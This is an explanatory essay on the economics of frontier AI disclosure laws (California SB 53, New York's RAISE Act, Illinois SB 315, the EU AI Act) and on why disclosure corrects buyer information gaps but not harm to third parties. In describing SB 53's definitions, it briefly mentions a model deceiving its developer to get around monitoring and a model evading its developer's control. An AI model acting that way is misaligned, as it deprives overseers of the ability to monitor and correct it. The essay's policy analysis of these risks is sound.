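# Catastrophic AI Risk as an Information Problem or an Externality: What Disclosure Can and Cannot Correct

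## The question, and what AI disclosure laws require

AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish what they know about their models' dangers or report it to a government office. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each adopted one. The usual economic argument for such laws is that buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Two imagined accidents show why that argument is hard to apply to the largest risks of AI.

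In one case, a company buys an AI system to manage its records, and the system corrupts them. In another, an attacker uses the same system to break into the network of a hospital that never bought it, and the hospital has to close its wards. The company's loss came from a deal it could have turned down. If the developer knew about the defect and the company did not, economists call this an information asymmetry. The hospital made no deal, so its loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and that the price does not reflect. The hospital is a third party, which here means anyone an AI system may harm who is not its developer, its customer or an investor in it.

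The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou wrote the classic account of externalities in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), though the word came later. One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring woods and whose owners pay nothing for the damage. Private cost is what an activity costs the people who take part in it, and social cost also includes what it costs everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model leaves the developer and its customers $10 million better off after all their own costs, and exposes outsiders to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected cost to outsiders is $50 million. Everyone who has a say in the release gains from it, but society as a whole has an expected net loss of $40 million.

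That is the puzzle about disclosure. It informs people who can refuse a deal, and nobody offered the hospital one.

Market-oriented analysts have proposed three ways disclosure might still protect the hospital. The first is public pressure, in which voters, neighbours, employees, journalists and campaigners read what a developer publishes and push it to behave differently. The second is investor discipline, in which shareholders and lenders who learn of a large risk sell their shares, charge more for capital or vote against the management. The third is later law, since a published record could give courts, insurers or tax authorities the facts they need to make a developer bear the cost of the harm. All three require the information to reach someone other than the victim, so it matters what the laws make developers disclose and who can see it.

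### What California requires

California's law is the only one of the three state laws whose duties already apply. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 does not prohibit any releases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and pointed out that it requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks but sets no particular standards for how well they must do so.

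Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" and has the full set of duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have to publish little more than a means of contact, a release date and the model's intended uses, but they must also report serious incidents.

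The public gets a safety framework and a release report. In the framework, a large developer describes how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and how it manages risks from models it uses only in-house. The developer must follow its published framework but can change it, as long as it posts any material change and a justification within 30 days. The release report summarises the risk assessments for a new model, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer may publish this report at release, without showing it to anyone outside beforehand. It may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

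Developers give other information to officials, and most of it is not made public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. These summaries and reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The public will see only an annual report to the Legislature and the governor, starting in 2027, in which the office aggregates the incidents and removes the names.

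The list of reportable incidents is short. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Developers must report an incident that caused no actual harm only if a model deceived them to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, earlier versions of the bill defined reportable incidents more broadly, and legislators narrowed the definition in response to opposition.

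SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. It bars developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks when they warn the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior with power to act. To be protected, employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that the developer has broken the law. The protection does not cover warnings to journalists, and the final rounds of amendment removed it for contractors.

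A large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a materially misleading statement, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. $1 million is 0.2 percent of the smallest annual revenue at which the full duties apply, so the penalty on its own is unlikely to change the decisions of a company that large. The Legislature seems not to have relied on the penalty alone, since it wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

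### Whose losses count

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
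- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The attack on the imagined hospital might well fall outside this definition. The clause on cyberattacks would not cover an attack in which a human criminal used the model as a tool, however many patients suffered. Even if the model ran the attack by itself, the harm would have to pass one of the two thresholds. The statute also excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

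Another exclusion bears directly on whether catastrophic AI risk is an information problem or an externality. Under section 22757.16, a fall in the value of a company's equity does not count as property damage or property loss. A scandal that cut a developer's market value by $20 billion would not be a catastrophe under this law if nobody was hurt and nothing was destroyed. The definition covers physical and material harm, so shareholders who want protection against a falling share price have to look to other laws.

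The equity clause probably began as a way of narrowing the bill, not as a statement about whom the law should serve, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the exemptions that legislators added to address opponents' concerns. The clause also covers anybody's shares, so if an attack halved the market value of a listed hospital chain, that loss would not count either. The rest of the definition treats customers and bystanders alike, so 51 deaths would satisfy it whichever group the victims came from. Still, a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model beyond anyone's control would mostly hurt people who were not customers, so in substance SB 53 applies a disclosure remedy to what is largely an externality.

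### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its equity clause. The three laws differ mainly in timing, deadlines, penalties and audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025 |
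| Training compute | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 | presumed above 10^25 |
| Revenue test for full duties | more than $500 million | more than $500 million | more than $500 million | none |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | without undue delay |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | yes | no |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

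Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' required frameworks as identical. New York's wording is a little tougher, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them.

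The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. The office can write rules and consider further publication requirements. Each large developer must file a statement that identifies its owners, down to stakes of 5 percent if the company is privately held. Unlike California's law, this article of New York law has no whistleblower section.

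Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. California's legislators had considered audits and dropped them. In Illinois, whistleblower protection and the requirement to file an ownership statement begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

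The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works, though the signed act may differ in detail. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

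Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to verification. That is fair, but the auditor verifies only that the developer complies with the disclosure section and with its own framework. If that framework tolerates a large risk to outsiders, a developer can follow it and still receive a clean audit.

The European rules, by contrast, require developers to mitigate risks as well as disclose information. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, inform the firms that build products on the model, and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, keep them secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office,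 a part of the European Commission. If European developers turn out to behave more safely, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from disclosure, so the American state laws are a better test of its effects.

### What Congress may change

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the other state laws would also have to yield. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts federal efforts since 2025 to decide whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the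 White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The bill to watch in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It covers developers above the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revision that would set a federal minimum instead, leaving more protective state laws in place. The full text had not appeared by the end of that month. The revision matters a great deal for Illinois, whose audit rules go beyond anything the other two states require.

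As of December 2, 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported a dispute over whether a federal bill should block state rules for three years. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still found it unclear what form federal action would take and thought the states might move faster. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models, but with Congress and the White House under different parties, it would not predict what might pass or when.

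## How disclosure corrects a buyer's lack of information

The company that lost its records in the first imagined accident would have been better off knowing about the defect before it signed. Honest sellers would have been better off too. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed that when buyers cannot judge quality, the sellers of good products may drop out of the market. His example was used cars (a "lemon" is a bad one), but the argument works just as well for AI systems.

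Suppose half of the AI systems on sale are reliable and half are not. A reliable system is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $80 to supply. An unreliable one is worth $40 and costs $30. Any of these sales could leave both sides better off, but buyers cannot tell the systems apart. Someone who picks at random has an even chance of getting a system worth $100 or one worth $40, and so offers at most $70. That does not cover the $80 cost of a reliable system, so the reliable sellers leave. Buyers realize this and cut their offers to $40 or less, and only unreliable systems are sold. If there were 100 systems, the possible gains from trade would be $1,500, of which $1,000 is lost.

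The outcome depends on the share of systems that are reliable. If it were at least two-thirds, an average system would be worth $80 or more and sellers of reliable systems could stay in the market. In the lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) works through a similar case with cars, in which the good ones disappear once lemons make up more than 40 percent. In Akerlof's own model, where quality varies continuously from worthless upwards, the whole market can vanish. Buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse to pay $1,000, and the same reasoning applies at any other price.

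Credible disclosure fixes this. If sellers can prove which systems are reliable, those sell for between $80 and $100, the others sell for between $30 and $40, and trade again produces the full $1,500 in gains.

Disclosure can also change what sellers build, which matters more for safety. In the example, making a system reliable adds $50 to its cost and $60 to its value. A seller who cannot prove the improvement gets the same price as everyone else and has no reason to spend the $50. As Akerlof put it, the returns to quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers. Once the seller can prove the improvement, the price can rise by up to $60, which is enough to cover the cost. But disclosure only gets sellers to take precautions that buyers are willing to pay for. If reliability added $70 to the cost instead of $50, sellers would still not provide it, because it is worth only $60 to buyers.

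### Why sellers might disclose without a law

Good sellers gain so much from proving their quality that, according to two papers from 1981, nobody needs to force them to do it under certain conditions. Suppose AI systems come in five equally common grades, worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to a buyer, and every seller knows its system's grade and can prove it for free.

1. If nobody discloses, buyers offer the average, $60. Sellers of the $100 and $80 systems do better by proving their grade.
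2. The systems whose sellers are still silent are now worth $40 on average, so sellers of the $60 systems disclose as well.
3. That leaves an average of $30, and sellers of the $40 systems disclose.
4. Only sellers of the $20 systems stay silent, and buyers know exactly what the silence means.

If buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, the seller does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it happens even when the seller is a monopolist. In his example, a seller offers closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller doesn't mention the number, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly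 six. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but may not misstate them.

Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, there is no case for requiring it by law. His argument assumes that lying is already banned. He thought a broad legal duty to disclose might do harm, because buyers who suffered a loss would sue over omitted facts, and sellers would protect themselves by disclosing so much that the important facts would be hard to find. But he asked readers to treat his conclusion "with extreme caution", because the theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly.

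He proposed that a seller who cannot prove quality in advance could offer a warranty. Suppose a seller charges $100 for an AI system and promises $60 back if it turns out to be unreliable. The buyer ends up with $100 of value either way, and so no longer needs to know whether the system is reliable. The seller makes $20 if the system is reliable and $10 if it is not. Similarly, according to *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), some AI service providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales.

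### Where the argument breaks down for frontier AI

Unravelling is much rarer in practice than in theory. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research, mainly on healthcare, education and finance, and finds that it often does not occur. The argument for unravelling assumes that buyers know the seller has the information, that they can check what is disclosed, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers treat silence as bad news. Frontier AI at least partly fails the first three conditions, and probably the fourth as well.

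The most serious gap is that a developer may not know how dangerous or unreliable its model is. If half of the sellers in the five-grade example have never tested their systems, a silent seller may be hiding a bad result or may have no result to hide. If the untested systems are as good on average as the tested ones, buyers will value a silent seller's system at about $51. Sellers who know that theirs is worth $20 or $40 then do better by staying silent, so the unravelling stops partway. Testing also becomes risky, because a seller might later have to reveal a bad result. SB 53 helps only a little, because it lets developers decide how thoroughly they test.

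Checking the facts is hard too. Grossman contrasted a count of apples, which buyers can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague for anyone to verify. A developer's statement that its safeguards are adequate is closer to the doctor's claim. Numerical results can also mislead. Tomei and colleagues cite a catalogue of 43 "questionable research practices" that make AI systems look more capable than they are without amounting to outright misconduct. Milgrom pointed out that his result also depends on buyers being able to verify that the seller has reported everything it knows. Illinois's auditors will see the unredacted documents, which partly meets this condition. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, would go further and have governments license competing private organisations to design and run the tests.

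Disclosure also costs money. In one of Autor's examples, paintings are worth 50% more to buyers than to their owners, and an appraisal costs $5,000. Only owners who value their paintings at $10,000 or more get them appraised, and the rest go unsold. An AI developer may lose more from publishing test results than from paying for the tests, because publication can give trade secrets to competitors or show attackers where a system is weak. SB 53 permits redactions for both reasons. These exceptions are sensible, but they weaken the inference that unravelling depends on, because customers can no longer assume that a redaction hides something bad.

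It is doubtful that buyers would draw that inference anyway. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where some players held information and others had to act on it. The informed players revealed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company with a purchasing department may do better than a volunteer in a simple game, and it can learn from software failures that happen every month. But nobody gets repeated feedback on catastrophes, so buyers are least likely to learn what a seller's silence means when the risk is catastrophic.

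Too much information can also be a problem. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he has heard, but he never learns how bad the rest is. A developer that chooses which benchmark scores to include in a product announcement is in much the same position as the salesman.

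There is a reasonable case for mandatory disclosure even if one cares only about buyers. Grossman allowed for one version of it in a footnote. A house can have so many possible defects that the buyer does not know what to ask, and a law can then require the seller to mention known defects. AI systems seem to fit that description at least as well as houses do. But such a law cannot make sellers aware of defects they have never looked for.

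### What a business customer can do with the information

Disclosure to a buyer changes what the seller does only if the buyer understands the document, would bear the harm it describes, and can refuse the deal or pay less. Business customers are a good test because they have more money and expertise than almost any other buyers of AI, so if disclosure does not work for them, it is unlikely to work for someone with a $20 subscription.

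Large companies understand the risks of the AI they buy only moderately well. Tomei and colleagues report that these companies are unsure how to measure, reduce or manage the risks of bringing AI into their operations, and that many systems are opaque, which makes their weaknesses hard to assess. Buyers also learn little from experience when a failure is hard to trace to its cause, a general problem that Dranove and Jin describe. If an AI system corrupts a company's records, the fault may lie with the model, the software around it or the employee who set it up. A standard disclosure format and an expert certifier would both help buyers understand these risks.

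The frameworks that SB 53 requires describe how a developer handles catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of control, so a company choosing a records system would learn almost nothing from them about the risks to its own records. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to inform firms that build products on their models, and that information is closer to what a customer wants to know.

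Business customers bear some of the harm. The company with the corrupted records has to rebuild them, apologise to its own clients and perhaps stop work for a week. An indemnity may pass part of that loss back to the developer. The indemnity makes the customer less careful about what it buys, but it also gives the developer a direct reason to fix the defect, so the system need not be less safe. None of this applies to harm to people outside the deal, such as the imagined hospital's patients.

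Buyers can refuse a model most easily before their first purchase. Many companies seem to have done so, if Tomei and colleagues are right that uncertainty about AI risk is a major barrier to adoption. Refusing gets harder once a company has built its products and trained its staff around one model, because switching means redoing much of that work. A small firm mostly has to accept the contract it is offered, while a government department or a very large company can demand tests and written guarantees before buying.

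Disclosure should work fairly well for business customers when a defect hurts the customer, shows up in use and comes to light before the customer is committed. Corrupted records fit that description reasonably well, as long as someone requires disclosure about them.

### Insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence

Tomei and colleagues build a whole approach to AI governance on this reasoning. They see AI risk as a market failure, partly because nobody measures it well, and they argue that standardised disclosure would let companies, insurers and investors put a price on it. Their formula for what an AI investment is worth to a company is

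RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a project has an expected return of $10 million, a σ of $6 million and a λ of 0.5. It is worth $7 million to the company. If better information cut the spread to $3 million, the same project would be worth $8.5 million, so a developer that could reassure its customers could charge them more.

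They add that missing information can also distort λ in either direction. Poorly informed investors may be too timid or, during a burst of enthusiasm, too bold. Disclosure would therefore raise spending on AI if investors were too timid and lower it if they were too bold, and we cannot tell from the formula alone which to expect.

They then describe four ways in which the information might change behaviour.

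- Insurers can charge less for safer systems or refuse to cover dangerous ones. The comparison is with commercial property, where owners facing higher premiums replaced roofs and made other improvements to get better rates.
- Auditors can check what a developer claims. After security problems at Zoom, the video-calling company hired outside security firms to examine its product and went on to introduce end-to-end encryption.
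- Large buyers can write safety requirements into their contracts. The examples are NASA's Apollo programme and the U.S. military, whose annual budget of $916 billion gives suppliers a strong reason to meet its standards.
- Investors can examine a company's risks before they put money in, which is what due diligence means. Here the example is BP, where the three credit investor pressure after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill with improving the company's safety and disclosure.

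In the first three examples, the harm fell on somebody who was already part of the deal. The property owners were protecting their own buildings and premiums, Zoom was protecting the customers it needed to keep, and NASA was protecting its own missions. In BP's case, much of the damage from the spill fell on people who had bought nothing from the company. But BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and its investors had good reason to care about harm to outsiders once the company had to pay for it. The case therefore supports liability as much as it supports due diligence.

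Tomei and colleagues "do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect societal interests", and they present their four mechanisms as a complement to regulation. They also note that E(X) covers only private returns and leaves out harm to others unless somebody deliberately adds it to the calculation.

Hadfield and Freedman are more sceptical. They argue that until public law settles who is liable for what, insurers cannot price AI risk and procurement rules cannot make purchases conditional on compliance. The point about procurement seems too strong, since companies such as Walmart and Apple already impose conditions on their suppliers by contract. The point about insurance is right for liability policies. An insurer that covers a company against claims from a hospital needs to know whether the hospital could win in court, whereas one that covers the company's own corrupted records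 mainly needs to know how often that happens and what it costs to repair.

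## Why informed buyers do not correct harm to third parties

Insurers, auditors and large customers can press a developer to make its systems safer when a failure would cost someone in the deal. A hypothetical example illustrates how strong that pressure is when most of the harm would fall on people outside the deal.

A developer can spend nothing, $1 billion or $5 billion on making a new model safer, which leaves a 2 percent, 1 percent or 0.5 percent chance, respectively, that the model causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe would do $1,000 billion of harm, of which $80 billion would fall on the developer, $40 billion on its customers and $880 billion on third parties. The last three columns show the safety spending plus the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability), in billions of dollars.

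| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Counting the developer's loss | Counting the developer's and customers' losses | Counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 20 |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 11 |
| $5 billion | 0.5% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 10 |

Spending $5 billion is best for society as a whole. But if customers know nothing about the risk, they pay the same price however much the developer spends. The developer then considers only its own loss and spends nothing.

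Now suppose the law makes the developer disclose the risk, and customers understand it perfectly. They reduce what they are willing to pay by their expected loss, and that loss is $0.8 billion if the developer spends nothing and $0.4 billion if it spends $1 billion. Spending the $1 billion is worthwhile because it brings in $0.4 billion more from customers and cuts the developer's own expected loss by $0.8 billion. Spending a further $4 billion would cut the combined expected loss of the developer and its customers by only $0.6 billion. It would also save third parties $4.4 billion, but they buy nothing from the developer, so their savings don't add to its revenue and it stops at $1 billion.

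Disclosure brings only the customers' share of the harm into the decision. Third parties still benefit from what customers pay for, since their expected loss falls from $17.6 billion to $8.8 billion. That side benefit is large in this example, where total costs fall by $9 billion out of a possible $10 billion.

That good result depends heavily on the numbers, though. The first $1 billion is worth spending only if the people who influence the decision stand to lose at least $100 billion. The developer alone is $20 billion short of that, and the customers' $40 billion makes up the difference. If customers had only $15 billion at stake, full disclosure would change nothing. The $5 billion option is worth buying only if the developer and its customers together stand to lose at least $800 billion, and even perfectly informed customers don't have that much at stake when 88 percent of the harm falls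 on people outside the deal.

The example also makes disclosure look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the same precaution protects everybody. Some precautions protect only third parties. A model that refuses to help a criminal break into a hospital's network is no more useful to a company that wants a records system, and it may be less useful if it also refuses legitimate security work. Customers would pay nothing extra for that precaution, and some would pay more for a model without it.

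Another generous assumption is that a customer can escape its share of the $40 billion by not buying. A customer can avoid corrupted records this way, but an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can control would also harm companies that turned the model down. One company's refusal would hardly affect whether the developer released the model, so the company has no reason to offer less for it to account for that loss. In the widest catastrophes customers are effectively third parties too, and the developer again spends nothing, even in a well-informed market. Some customers might pay more out of concern for strangers, but they will find that hard to keep up if their competitors buy the cheaper model.

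### The limit on what a developer can lose

Making the developer legally liable for the whole $1,000 billion would not raise its share if its assets and insurance come to $80 billion, because it would pay at most that much and then go bankrupt. It would still spend nothing unless customers pressed it to.

Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that such a company takes too little care and is too willing to take up dangerous activities. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it would not have to pay if uninsured.

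The limit affects which precautions a developer takes, as well as how much it spends. Once a catastrophe is big enough to bankrupt the developer, further damage costs it nothing. Suppose an emergency shut-off system would cut the damage from $1,000 billion to $200 billion without making a catastrophe less likely. Third parties could benefit greatly, but the developer would lose its $80 billion either way. So the larger the possible catastrophe, the smaller the share of the damage that affects the developer's decisions.

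Bankruptcy also weakens the indemnities that some AI suppliers offer their customers. In a catastrophe, every customer would claim at once, probably alongside very many third parties, and the supplier might have little left to pay any of them. Compulsory insurance and corrective taxes might get around this limit, but both require someone to estimate the risk before the harm happens.

### Why the victims cannot pay for safety themselves

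If third parties would gain $4.4 billion from the extra safety spending, they could in principle offer to pay for it. Ronald Coase, a British economist, made the general argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. If bargaining costs nothing and a fence costs less than the damage, the rancher will pay for the fence if the law makes him liable, and the farmer will pay for it if the law does not.

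In the example, going from $1 billion to $5 billion would leave the developer and its customers $3.4 billion worse off and third parties $4.4 billion better off. Any payment from third parties between those two amounts would leave both sides better off. Split among eight billion people, that would be 43 to 55 cents each.

That deal is almost impossible to arrange, even at such a low price. Collecting 50 cents from every person on Earth would cost much more than 50 cents per person. Anyone who refused to pay would get the same protection as everyone else, so most people would have good reason to let others pay. The hospital can't know in advance that an attacker will choose it. And if the catastrophe could end or permanently damage civilisation, many of the people with most to lose have not been born, so they can't pay or sign anything.

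Legally requiring a developer to get consent from everyone it puts at risk wouldn't help much, because any one of them could hold out for more money. If the public instead paid developers to be safe, it would have to pay every developer, including new ones, and a developer that expected to be paid for being careful would have a reason to look dangerous. Governments can bargain for their own citizens, but several of the leading developers are based in the United States, and about 96 percent of the world's people live elsewhere.

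In "The Problem of Social Cost," Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption and spent much of the article on what the law should do when bargaining is costly. Disclosure removes one obstacle to bargaining, since two sides can't agree on a price for a risk that only one of them knows about. That could be enough for two parties, like Coase's rancher and farmer, to reach a deal.

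James Miller, an economist who has written a free-market textbook, takes this reasoning further in his essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* (2024). The neighbours of a noisy bakery can negotiate with the owner or move away. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, too many people are affected to negotiate, but the city government can deal with it. Pollution that spreads around the world requires countries to cooperate, which they do badly. If the benefits come now and the damage comes much later, politicians have little reason to act. Finally, people may disagree about whether the pollution is harmful, and political leaders may not understand how it works. Miller thinks existential risk from AI has all of these features at once.

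Disclosure could help with the last of these, disagreement and confusion, but it would do little about the others. Miller argues that even if everyone involved knew they were pushing humanity towards extinction, and would give up a lot of money to make it less likely, competition could keep them going. An employee who quits on principle usually just gets replaced.

His argument addresses only people who already believe that smarter-than-human AI would be a serious threat to human survival. It is also more convincing about employees than about chief executives, who decide where a company's money goes. He tentatively suggests letting AI companies agree among themselves to slow down, although he generally favours competition. He concedes that the companies would make higher profits and innovate less, and that they might become dangerously powerful. Each company would also be tempted to cheat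 on the agreement.

### What competition does to the developers' share

Now suppose that four equal developers divide the business instead of one having all of it, so that each has $20 billion to lose and its customers have $10 billion. A catastrophe caused by any of the four models would ruin all four developers. If one developer spends $1 billion to halve the chance that its own model causes a catastrophe, it and its customers save only $0.3 billion, so none of the four will spend the money, even if their customers are perfectly informed. The other three developers and their customers are now third parties too.

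Competition makes this worse, because a more careful developer may also be slower. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), many AI companies probably see falling behind their competitors as a more obvious threat to their survival than a rare and uncertain liability.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Firms compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Being first is worth a great deal, but the technology might cause a catastrophe, called "doom" in the model. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes doom less likely but delays the firm's arrival at AGI, which lowers its chance of winning.

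With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. One reason is that a firm's safety work mainly matters if its own system arrives first, which might happen half the time with two firms and a tenth of the time with ten. A firm needs speed to arrive first at all. If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, dividing it among more firms means that more of it goes to speed, which makes catastrophe more likely.

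Their most worrying result is that when there are more than a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the four developers has $20 billion to lose, AGI carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, and the winner gains $16 billion if there is no catastrophe.

- If nobody builds AGI, each developer's expected gain is zero.
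- The developer that builds it first has an expected loss of $2 billion, because it has an even chance of gaining $16 billion or losing $20 billion.
- Each of the other three has an expected loss of $10 billion, because it shares the catastrophe and gets none of the prize.

A developer that drops out while the others continue therefore expects to lose $10 billion. If it stays in, with a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects to lose $8 billion. So it stays in, and so do the rest, although all four would prefer that nobody built AGI. Dziuda gave much the same explanation to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

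Telling these developers that the catastrophe would be worse than they thought might not change anything. If each had $200 billion to lose instead of $20 billion, the expected loss would be $92 billion from winning and $100 billion from losing, which is still a gap of $8 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument in general form. The catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out when they decide when to deploy, and its size does not deter them. The same arithmetic partly answers the objection that developers would die too.

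The cancellation depends on the race going ahead at the same level of risk whatever one firm does. But a leading developer's speed probably affects the risk, and then the size of the catastrophe matters again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The paper focuses mainly on equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. If the risk is low enough, racing is the only such equilibrium. If it is high enough, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would rather slow down for a while. In between, the firms may end up either racing or holding back. Better information about the risk could therefore help if it showed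 developers that the danger was greater than they had believed, but do harm if it reassured them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the shared danger from the desire to win. In the paper's main scenario, three AI labs race through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

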